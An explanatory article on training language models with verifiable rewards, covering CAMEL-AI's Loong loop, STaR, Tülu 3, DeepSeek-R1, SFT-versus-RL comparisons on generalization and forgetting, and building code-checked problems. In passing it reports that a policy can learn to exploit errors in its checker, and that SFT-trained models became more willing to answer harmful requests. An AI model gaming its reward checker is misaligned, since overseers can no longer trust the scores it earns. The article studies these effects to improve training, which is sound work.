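# Training language models to reason with rewards from executed answers

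## How the training loop works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with an answer. A program compares that answer with a reference answer, and the training procedure then changes the model to make replies like the successful ones more likely. People do not have to write worked solutions or grade the reasoning, so training can run through millions of attempts. The method needs reliable reference answers, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in most other fields. One way to get more of them is to write and run a program that computes the answer to each problem. Loong, an open-source project that the research community CAMEL-AI introduced in 2025, takes this approach in subjects such as physics, finance and graph theory.

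### The parts of the loop

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It generates a reply by sampling one token after another from these probabilities, starting from a text called the prompt, which here contains the problem.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores for what it does rather than from examples to copy. Researchers call the system being trained the policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over replies to a prompt, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the model samples its replies, it can answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Training depends on this variation because it works by favoring some of the model's own attempts over others.

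The chain of thought is the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, from the prompt to the final answer. The environment is everything outside the policy. It supplies the problem, receives the reply and returns a number, the reward. The checker, which most papers call a verifier, is the part of the environment that decides whether the reply is right. A checker for mathematics usually looks for the final answer in a fixed place. In CAMEL-AI's tutorial, for instance, the model has to put its answer in a box, and an extractor pulls out the contents before any comparison.

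Papers also use the word "agent", which means nearly the same thing as "policy" in a loop where the model gives a single reply.

### One turn of the Loong loop

CAMEL-AI's *Loong* (2025) describes a design that starts from a seed dataset of questions that people gathered by hand and that code can solve. In each turn of the loop, a language model called the generator receives some of the seed problems and writes a new question, along with a program that should answer it. The environment runs the program to produce the executed answer. The trainable agent receives only the question and reasons in prose, without running code. The checker then compares the agent's answer with the executed answer and issues a reward if the two mean the same thing.

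The generator and the trainable agent may be language models of similar ability. To let one teach the other, CAMEL-AI's design relies on the hypothesis that a model with a code interpreter solves problems much more reliably than one that reasons only in prose. If the programs were wrong as often as the agent, a match between their answers would show only that two unreliable sources had agreed. CAMEL-AI still expects many of the generated answers to be wrong, and filters them before training.

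Loong's graph example shows a complete turn. The question gives a graph with the edges (1,2), (2,3), (3,4) and (4,1), and asks whether it is 3-regular. A graph is 3-regular if every vertex has degree 3, which means that exactly three edges meet there. A program for this question can be very short:

```python
edges = [(1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 1)]
degree = {v: 0 for edge in edges for v in edge}
for a, b in edges:
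    degree[a] += 1
    degree[b] += 1
print(all(d == 3 for d in degree.values()))
```

The four edges form a square, so every vertex has degree 2. Vertex 1, for example, lies on (1,2) and (4,1). The program prints `False`, which is the executed answer.

Suppose the agent replies: "Each vertex lies on exactly two edges, so every degree is 2. A 3-regular graph needs degree 3 everywhere. Answer: False." The checker finds a match, and the environment returns the full reward, which is 10 by default in CAMEL-AI's software. On another rollout, the agent might reply: "The edges close into a cycle, so each vertex connects to all three of the others. Answer: True." The edges do form a cycle, but vertex 1 has no edge to vertex 3. The checker finds no match, and the reward is zero.

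The reply "A graph with four vertices can never be 3-regular. Answer: False." gives a wrong reason, because joining each of four vertices to the other three produces a 3-regular graph. But its final answer is correct, and the checker compares only answers, so the reply earns as much as one with sound reasoning. This problem is worst on yes-or-no questions, where a policy that answered at random would collect the reward half the time.

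### The objective

Training aims to make the average reward as high as possible. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to fine-tune models, states this objective in its plainest form:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a problem from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a reply that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces for it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value, which is the average over all problems and replies, with each reply counted in proportion to its probability.

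If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the expected reward on a problem is the probability that the policy answers it correctly. The training program can't list every possible reply, so it estimates this probability from samples. If the policy attempts the graph question 16 times and correctly answers "False" 12 times, the estimate is 12/16, or 0.75. An update that makes the 12 correct replies more likely and the other four less likely should raise the expected reward.

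The policy itself generates the replies in the formula, so the training data change as the model changes. Researchers call such data on-policy. The formula has no separate term for the chain of thought, which is part of $y$. The update changes the probability of its tokens along with the rest, but when the reward depends only on the final answer, the chain of thought affects the reward only through the answer it leads to. The policy can therefore learn ways of reasoning that no person demonstrated, but it can also keep bad ones that happen to lead to correct answers.

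### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Loong explains how to build such a loop but doesn't report results from training in one. In April 2025 CAMEL-AI wrote that it was working on training models of different sizes in the environment and would report the results in a forthcoming paper. The Loong paper of September 2025 presented the data and the environment and tested existing models on the problems, but left the reinforcement learning to future work. No trained model seems to have followed. CAMEL-AI's description of the project's repository lists seed datasets and scripts for generation, checking and training, but no model trained in the loop. By January 2026 the group was writing about environments for a different kind of system, agents that work at a computer's command line. The evidence that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning therefore comes from other projects, beginning several years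 earlier.

In 2022, most researchers who wanted a model to reason step by step either paid people to write out reasoning or put a few worked examples in the prompt. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the model produce its own training data. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, about ten worked examples and had it write reasoning and answers for thousands of questions. They discarded attempts with wrong answers, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model until its performance stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, it reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, against 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning.

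Zelikman and colleagues showed that STaR, though it resembles ordinary fine-tuning, approximates the objective above. Discarding a wrong attempt amounts to giving it a reward of zero, and fine-tuning on a right one raises its probability. They also found that progress stops once the model has learned from the problems it can solve, because a problem it never solves provides no training signal. To get past this limit, they showed the model the correct answer, asked it for reasoning that leads there, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had found it without the hint. They also warned that a good deal of poor reasoning passes the filter when a question has few possible answers, as the 3-regular question does.

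The name came two years later. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". At the time, developers commonly used reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful, and the reward came from a reward model, a second neural network that had learned to predict which replies people prefer. The Tülu 3 team kept that setup but put a simple check in the place of the reward model. A correct reply earned 10 and any other reply 0. Their objective also subtracts a penalty:

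$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,v(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The term $v$ is the reward from the check. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The value 10 matters only relative to $\beta$, because doubling both the reward and $\beta$ would leave the best policy the same.

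The team trained on about 30,000 prompts, drawn from two mathematics datasets and from instructions with checkable constraints. The gains were small. Their 8-billion-weight model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. Its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-weight model did not improve on GSM8K, probably because it already scored 93.5%. On these figures alone, RLVR would have seemed useful only as a finishing step.

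*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a large model straight after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company did not train the model on worked examples first. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to placing the reasoning between the required markers, and it ignored the content of the reasoning. During training, the average accuracy of this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%.

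The replies also grew much longer, and in more of them the model reviewed its work or tried another approach. The reward did not directly depend on either change. An automatic check mattered because the run was so large. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 replies each, for a total of about 5.3 million replies over 10,400 steps.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument. For DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for users, the company therefore started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce the replies in a dataset.

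Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the work in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025), the researcher Lewis Tunstall said that R1 had "kick-started a revolution" and that other groups were applying its methods to existing models and trying to extend those methods beyond mathematics and code. Loong is one attempt at such an extension.

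Training of this kind is routine in 2026. Early in the year, Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, judged that reinforcement learning environments had become central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cited a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in a year. Smaller developers use the method too. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RLVR as the last stage of training, after SFT, for both the version of its model that follows instructions directly and the version that reasons at length first. The developers chose RLVR because every prompt in their collection had an unambiguous automatic check, so they did not need a reward model, whose errors might have overwhelmed the training signal.

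### One reply or several actions

Loong's graph question, the Tülu 3 runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero all use a single-turn loop, in which the policy receives a problem, writes one reply and gets one verdict. CAMEL-AI's *SingleStepEnv* implements this loop. Calling `reset` returns a question. Calling `step` with the reply returns the reward, a flag that the episode has ended, and a placeholder for the next observation.

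In a multi-turn loop, the agent uses each observation to choose its next action. CAMEL-AI's example is tic-tac-toe, where the agent picks a square, the opponent moves, and the agent sees the new board and chooses again. This is closer to the definition in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which describes agents as systems that act, observe the effects, and use the feedback to adapt how they act. The single-turn loop can be programmed as a special case. The training library rLLM, for example, defines its single-turn environment as a multi-turn environment with the maximum number of turns set to one.

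Single-turn and multi-turn rollouts differ in more than length during training. The policy writes every token after the prompt in a single-turn rollout, but in a multi-turn rollout some of the text comes from outside, such as an opponent's move or the output of a program the agent chose to run. The expected reward is then an average over those responses as well as over the policy's own choices. Credit is also harder to assign. An agent that loses at tic-tac-toe after four moves may have made only one mistake, and a single reward at the end of the game isn't enough to identify it. A long chain of thought has the same difficulty, because one reward covers thousands of tokens, but the problem stays fixed while the model works on it, whereas a bad first move in a game changes every position the agent sees afterwards.

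## Choosing between the loop and fine-tuning on a fixed dataset

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written solutions is the main alternative to the loop and usually costs less. Both methods work by raising the log-probability of particular replies.

### The two gradients

The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which to change the weights so that the quantity grows fastest. SFT on a dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ of problems $x$ with written replies $y$ follows this gradient:

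$$g_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset weights every reply equally. The model gets a target at every token, because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The loop follows the gradient of the expected reward. For one problem, the expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$ over all possible replies. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, and its gradient equals $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own replies:

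$$g_{\mathrm{loop}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The two formulas differ in who wrote $y$ and in the weight $r(x,y)$. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the wrong replies drop out. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the policy's success rate on problem $x$. Then the gradient for that problem is

$$p_\theta(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\;r(x,y)=1}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

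The expectation is the SFT gradient on a dataset of the policy's own correct replies. One step of the loop is therefore an SFT step on those replies, scaled by the success rate. On the graph question, where 12 of 16 replies are correct, the loop adds the 12 gradients and divides by 16, which gives 0.75 times their average.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached the same result in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, starting instead from GRPO, a common update rule for the loop. They removed its KL penalty and its comparison between rollouts on the same problem, which left SFT on the model's own accepted replies. To shorten reasoning, they accepted a reply only if it was correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens.

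The scaling factor affects how much each problem influences the model. A problem that the policy solves once in 16 attempts gets a twelfth of the weight of one that it solves 12 times. A fine-tuning set with one correct reply per problem gives both the same weight, so it puts relatively more weight on hard problems than this plain form of the loop does.

The equality holds for a single step. After that, the loop samples new replies from the updated policy, while a fixed dataset stays the same. The loop can also learn from wrong replies. In the formula above they have weight zero, but most practical versions subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of the rollouts on that problem, so that a wrong reply gets a negative weight and the update lowers its probability. The loop requires only a reference answer, such as one of Loong's executed answers, and no written solution.

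Some methods lie between the two. In rejection sampling, either a stronger model or the model in training generates several replies to each problem, the checker discards the wrong ones, and SFT runs on the rest. STaR repeats this process in rounds, using replies from the model in training. In on-policy distillation, the model in training is the student. It generates the replies, and a teacher, usually a stronger model, supplies its probabilities for each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This gives a target at every token, as SFT does, on text that the student produced.

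| Method | Who writes the replies | When new replies arrive | What judges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a fixed dataset | People or another model | Never | Whoever built the dataset |
| Rejection sampling | Another model or the one in training | Never, or once a round | The checker |
| On-policy distillation | The model in training | Throughout training | A teacher model, token by token |
| The loop | The model in training | Throughout training | The checker |

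### Transfer to other subjects

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) found that, on synthetic tasks, models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) generalized to situations that were not in their training, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tended to memorize. Huan and colleagues later reported a similar pattern for models trained on mathematics problems and tested in other subjects.

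The slogan is often repeated without the conditions behind it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that Chu's team did not use long chains of thought in the SFT data, and that Huan's team trained for only a short time. In many such comparisons, the RL models had also been trained on far more replies than the SFT models.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to compare RL and SFT on equal data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same 17,391 mathematics problems. Under RL, the model wrote eight rollouts per problem. For SFT, they began with one correct reply for each problem that was solved at least once in 128 attempts. They then averaged each model's scores across twelve tests of general reasoning, ranging from planning puzzles to health-care exams.

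RL raised this average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on replies from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached only 34.9. SFT on replies from the RL-trained model reached 38.7, and SFT on a mix of 70% replies from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B reached 40.1. In mathematics itself, SFT did about as well as RL.

Part of this gap may reflect answer formatting more than reasoning. Answering in the expected form is useful, but it isn't what people usually mean by generalization. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The SFT model trained on Qwen3-14B's replies scored 1.1%, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read. The RL-trained model scored 45.7%. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the difference between the two models' averages. On the other ten of the twelve tests, the RL-trained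 model averages 44.7 and this SFT model averages 41.7.

When Hou's team then increased the SFT data to as many correct rollouts per problem as RL had produced (39,623 in all), SFT came close to RL. They next added 98,641 rollouts with wrong answers, for a total of 138,264, and trained the model to reproduce both the correct and the wrong ones. SFT on the RL-trained model's rollouts then scored 43.7, level with RL. SFT on a mixture with 10% of its data from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4, but the standard errors are about 0.4 and exclude variation between training runs, so this doesn't establish that SFT outperformed RL.

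Surprisingly, training on wrong answers did no harm. Hou and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, grade a sample of the wrong rollouts, and it judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of them. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong rollouts with new correct ones left the score about the same, at 43.4. They also found that larger datasets contained more of the rarer solution methods and models trained on them used those methods more often on other tests.

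Even with 138,264 rollouts from Qwen3-14B, the weaker source, SFT scored only 36.7. The datasets that let SFT match RL came wholly or mostly from a model that had already been trained with RL on the same problems, so the loop had already been run. Hou and colleagues show how a team with an RL-trained model can pass its abilities on, but their results give a team starting from scratch much less reason to skip the loop. The difference between sources was smaller for a second starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where SFT on Qwen3-14B's replies scored 39.7 and RL scored 42.5.

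All the main SFT runs in that comparison lasted one epoch, a single pass through the data. Ren and colleagues had already found that this can be a bad point to stop. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by Qwen3-32B and confirmed by an automatic check. After one epoch, the model showed the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics, small gains in science and programming, and worse instruction following.

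They then trained for eight epochs. On many tests outside mathematics, performance dipped, recovered and ended higher than the starting model's. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Reply length was a rough guide to progress. It rose sharply early on, when scores were lowest, and fell as they recovered.

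The two papers' results are both compatible with returning to each problem several times, with different solutions where possible, although they seem to disagree about the value of repetition. Ren's team got better results from 2,500 problems seen eight times than from 20,000 seen once, with the number of training steps fixed (59.9% against 46.8% on the science questions). Hou's team kept computation fixed and got better results from more distinct rollouts than from repeating fewer of them. Hou's model was trained on each problem about eight times in both cases, so the comparison was between eight different replies and repeats of the same few.

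The quality of the solutions mattered a great deal. When Ren's team used solutions from the public NuminaMath collection as an example of low-quality data, the programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on long reasoning about Countdown, a toy game of combining given numbers to reach a target, raised the science score to 53.0% and the 2024 AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%. Countdown contains no science, so the model had probably picked up habits such as checking results and backing out of failed attempts. Weaker models gained little or got worse on the same kind of data, and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its benefits. Not all of the larger models recovered. InternLM2.5-20B ended at 46.9% on instruction following, down from 51.1%.

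The models' reasoning improved, but they also became less safe. After SFT on long reasoning, they were more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes justifying their answers with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues found that safety fell much more when the training solutions included chains of thought than when the same solutions were used without them. A developer who judges SFT only by reasoning scores would miss this loss of safety.

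### Forgetting

A model can also lose abilities it had before training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The evidence favors the loop more clearly here.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on one task at a time, then tested them on the other tasks, as well as on mathematics and two safety tests. For SFT they used correct replies from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, giving first the change on the trained task and then the average change on the other tasks, both in percentage points.

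| Trained task | SFT | Loop without a baseline (REINFORCE) | Loop with a group baseline (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

SFT learned instruction following better than either form of the loop did, but it damaged the other abilities every time. It also damaged ordinary conversation. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, the model's replies beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown, and none after SFT on Countdown. A lower learning rate reduced SFT's forgetting, but the model then scored lower on the new task, even with more epochs.

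Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same contrast in work done at about the same time. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. As accuracy on the new task rose, RL left the older abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT wore them down. They proposed that forgetting depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, measured by the KL divergence on prompts from the new task:

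$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The researchers built a toy problem to test this with little compute. A small network looked at a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Many policies could therefore be perfect. The SFT labels pushed the network toward one of these policies, chosen arbitrarily, while RL could lead it to any of them. The network had already learned to recognize pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by how much accuracy it lost on that task.

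A curve based on the KL divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across the networks, regardless of training method. For the language models, it explained 71%. Shenfeld's team then ran SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original behavior, and this network forgot even less than the ones trained with RL. SFT can therefore preserve old abilities if its data stay close enough to what the model already does, but written solutions are rarely that close.

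The loop's replies have this property automatically because the policy wrote them. Suppose we remove the wrong replies from the policy's distribution over replies to a problem and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the result has the smallest KL divergence from the policy of any distribution that always gives a right answer. That divergence is $-\log p_\theta(x)$. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.29 for the graph question, which has a success rate of 0.75, and 4.6 for a problem that the policy solves once in 100 attempts. So when the model almost always fails, even the nearest correct behavior is some distance from the policy.

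The proof covers less than the experiments suggest. It uses the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one, but in the experiments the divergence from the old distribution to the new one predicted forgetting. The accompanying theorem about a whole training run also assumes that the set of possible policies is convex, which is not generally true of neural networks.

Chen and colleagues also trace the difference to on-policy data, and their experiments help rule out other causes. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models on instruction following. Removing the baseline reduced how much the model learned but mostly not how much it retained, as the table shows. SFT on correct replies that the model had written before training still caused heavy forgetting, even though, by the identity above, it is close to the loop at the first step. Most of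 the forgetting disappeared when they collected new replies at the start of each epoch, so a model's own replies seem to protect it from forgetting only if they are reasonably recent.

But they found a weaker correlation between KL divergence and forgetting (0.52 across their models, methods and tasks). For one small Llama model trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own initial replies produced a smaller divergence than SFT on the larger model's replies (39 against 48) but a larger drop on other tasks (35 points against 29). KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign during training, but the old abilities still need to be tested directly.

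RL can also cause forgetting. Chen's team simulated a policy as a probability curve with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. RL moved the second peak and left the first in place, while SFT drew probability away from the first. When the new task was far from anything the policy already did, RL also caused forgetting. When the policy had only one peak, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. Shenfeld's team add that nobody has explained why a large shift on a new task disrupts old abilities, and that they did not test the largest models.

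### Fresh replies and failures

The loop samples fresh replies and, with a baseline, also learns from wrong ones. To see which of these prevents forgetting, Shenfeld's team compared four methods on the chemistry task. GRPO does both. A second version of the loop ignored wrong replies, which makes it the same as SFT on the model's current correct answers. Ordinary SFT does neither, and SimPO learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong replies. Models trained on fresh replies forgot little, while those trained on fixed data forgot much more. Learning from wrong replies made no visible difference to forgetting.

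Model size affects how well the model learns the new task. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained models to pick the one correct program out of two to five candidates without running any of them. The programs had been run beforehand to find out which one was correct. Across four test sets, the full GRPO recipe averaged 44.4% with 1.5 billion weights and 80.5% with 14 billion, compared with 32.1% for guessing.

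Models trained only on correct fresh replies scored about 12.6 points lower at every size. The smallest model scored 32.3%, no better than chance. In the larger models, the reward stopped rising during training and sometimes fell. Chen's results are consistent with this. The Llama model gained 7.5 points on Countdown without a baseline and 60.4 with one.

To test the value of fresh data, Venkatkrishna's team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies collected before training. DPO trailed GRPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion weights but by only 6.7 at 14 billion. The smallest model had largely broken down, giving a readable answer less than half the time. At 14 billion weights, DPO cost about $7 per training step, including data preparation, and GRPO about $37. On the hardest comparisons, where the wrong programs passed at least 70% of their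 tests, DPO did as well as GRPO. For a large model that already reasons well, a good fixed dataset that includes failures can be better value for money. The models were judging programs rather than solving problems, so the exact figures may not apply to problem solving.

How fresh the replies must be probably depends on the goal. Chen's team found that generating new replies once an epoch was enough to prevent most forgetting. Zhao and colleagues needed fresher replies to shorten a model's reasoning. Their method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average reply from 10,178 tokens to 2,186 while its accuracy stayed at about 60%. When they generated replies for 50 training steps at a time with a 7-billion-parameter model, the replies shortened only modestly and accuracy fell substantially. They trained only on correct replies throughout. This worked because their models could already solve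 the problems and only had to learn to favor their shorter solutions.

### How to choose

It makes sense to check first whether a strong model or a group of experts can supply correct solutions with full reasoning. If so, SFT is the way to use them that takes the least compute. Ren's results suggest training for several epochs and not judging the outcome by an early dip in performance. Training on poor solutions can be worse than having none. If only final answers exist, as with most executed answers, the options are the loop and rejection sampling.

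The next thing to measure is the model's starting success rate. Sampling 16 rollouts on each of a few hundred problems gives a rough estimate. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 rollouts, but at a success rate of 1% the chance is 15%. If most problems produce no successes, the model has almost nothing to learn from in the loop and needs SFT or easier problems first. If it already solves nearly all of them, it needs harder problems.

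The checker needs more scrutiny for the loop than for SFT. A checker used to filter a dataset runs once, and people can inspect the result before training. In the loop, it scores every rollout while the policy shifts toward whatever gets rewarded, so the policy can learn to exploit a consistent error in the checker. If the checker is weak and a strong teacher model is available, SFT on the teacher's solutions or on-policy distillation is safer.

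The loop needs more compute than fine-tuning on a fixed dataset because it has to generate many replies during training, and generation is slow. Rejection sampling with new replies each epoch avoids some of this extra compute, and Chen's evidence suggests it also avoids most of the forgetting. Zhao's version of the loop, which trains only on accepted replies, used about half the memory and half the time per step of a comparable RL method. Both are reasonable when the model already succeeds fairly often. When it still has a lot to learn, the results with GRPO favor the full loop despite the extra compute.

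Many developers use both methods, SFT first and then the loop. DeepSeek-R1 and Mellum2 were trained in this order, and the *Aletheia* experiments began with models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's replies. SFT teaches the model a readable format and raises its success rate enough that rewards are common. The loop can then improve on the solutions in the dataset. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that a large enough model can do without SFT, though its output is somewhat less readable.

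Running SFT before the loop can erase abilities and weaken safety. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that RL can restore some of what SFT erased, but also that a high score after SFT can be a poor guide to the score after RL. It is therefore worth testing general abilities and safety between the two stages, and choosing among SFT versions by giving each a short trial run in the loop.

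## Making problems whose answers come from running code

The training loop needs problems with reliable answers that the model solves some of the time. To make them, developers commonly collect seed problems and have a model generate new questions from them. They then have a model write a program to answer each question, and they run the program in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer where faulty code can do no damage). Finally, they filter the results and remove duplicates and questions that overlap with test sets.

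### Seed problems

CAMEL-AI collected 8,729 seed problems for Loong, spread unevenly across 12 domains. Chemistry has 3,076 problems and advanced mathematics 1,611, while mathematical programming has 76 and computational biology 51. A generator that picks seeds at random would base about 35% of its questions on chemistry and 0.6% on computational biology. Picking a domain at random first, then a seed within it, would even this out, but the generator would reuse each biology seed about 60 times as often as each chemistry seed, and its biology questions would probably become repetitive.

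For several domains, CAMEL-AI started from published problems with known answers. In mathematics, OpenAI's model o3-mini wrote a program for each of the harder training problems in the MATH set, and CAMEL-AI kept the problems whose programs gave the right answer. In computational biology, a second model also checked that each program did a calculation instead of printing the known answer. This procedure favors problems a model can already turn into working code, so the seed problems may underrepresent the hardest problems in a field.

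The graph theory seeds began as code examples from networkx, a Python library for graphs. CAMEL-AI went through 896 networkx functions and found usage examples for 370 of them. It dropped examples that involved randomness or had several valid outputs, then used a model to turn the rest into questions. After checking the results by hand, it was left with 178 seeds. The 3-regular question comes from one line of networkx code.

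### New questions and programs

CAMEL-AI compared three ways of generating questions from seeds. Few-shot prompting shows the model a few seeds and asks for new problems in the same style. Self-Instruct prompts the model repeatedly for more varied questions. Evol-Instruct changes a seed, for instance by making it more general, specific or complex.

GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 100 logic questions and 100 physics questions for each strategy. A second agent running the same model wrote a program to solve each question. DeepSeek-R1 then judged whether the question made sense and whether the program solved it.

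In logic, 92.6% of the few-shot questions passed. With Self-Instruct, the judge rejected 44.8% of the questions, and with Evol-Instruct, 55.0% of the programs did not run. The table gives the results for physics, along with two models' accuracy on the questions.

| Source of the physics questions | Passed | GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 93.9% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
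| Self-Instruct | 82.0% | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Evol-Instruct | 56.2% | 62.0% | 70.3% |
| The seeds themselves | – | 71.8% | 77.4% |

Few-shot prompting produced the most reliable questions, but they were easier than the seed questions, and a model that already solves 93% of its problems can learn little more from them. CAMEL-AI concludes that Evol-Instruct is valuable for training despite its failures because it makes substantially harder questions.

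That may be right, but a low score can also mean that the executed answer is wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and its accuracy falls along with the pass rate. Both columns partly measure how often DeepSeek-R1 and the program agree. A developer who wants hard questions has to separate them from questions with wrong answers, for example by having people check a sample of those that strong models are marked wrong on.

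Bad questions that get through the filter are a bigger problem than the 56% pass rate, because rejected questions are easy to replace.

### What a successful run proves

A program can run without error and still give the wrong answer to the question. For example, the probability that two cards drawn from a full deck are both aces is 4/52 × 3/51, or about 0.0045. A program might instead compute 4/52 × 4/52 and print 0.0059, which would be correct only if the first card were put back before the second was drawn. With 0.0059 as the reference answer, training would reward the policy for making the same mistake.

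The sandbox can catch some other faults. Crashes are obvious, a time limit stops endless loops, and running each program twice exposes many answers that depend on chance. None of these checks would catch the card error.

Loong's medicine seeds give an idea of how common such errors are. CAMEL-AI took 1,192 problems from MedCalc-Bench, a test of clinical calculations, and had GPT-4.1 write programs for them using a library of ready-made medical calculators. Of these programs, 1,117 ran, but only 916 printed the known answer. The other 201 (18%) gave a different result, though some of the mismatches may come from the simple text matching CAMEL-AI used to compare answers. A newly generated question has no known answer to compare with, so the error would go unnoticed.

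### Keeping problems where code and prose agree

To filter out wrong answers, CAMEL-AI solves each generated question a second time with a model that reasons in prose, and keeps the question only if the two answers agree. It expects the two methods to rarely agree on a wrong answer because they work so differently, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Let $a$ be the chance that both methods are right, $b$ the chance that both are wrong, and $c$ the chance that two wrong answers coincide. If each question has one right answer, the share of kept answers that are right is

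$$\frac{a}{a + bc}$$

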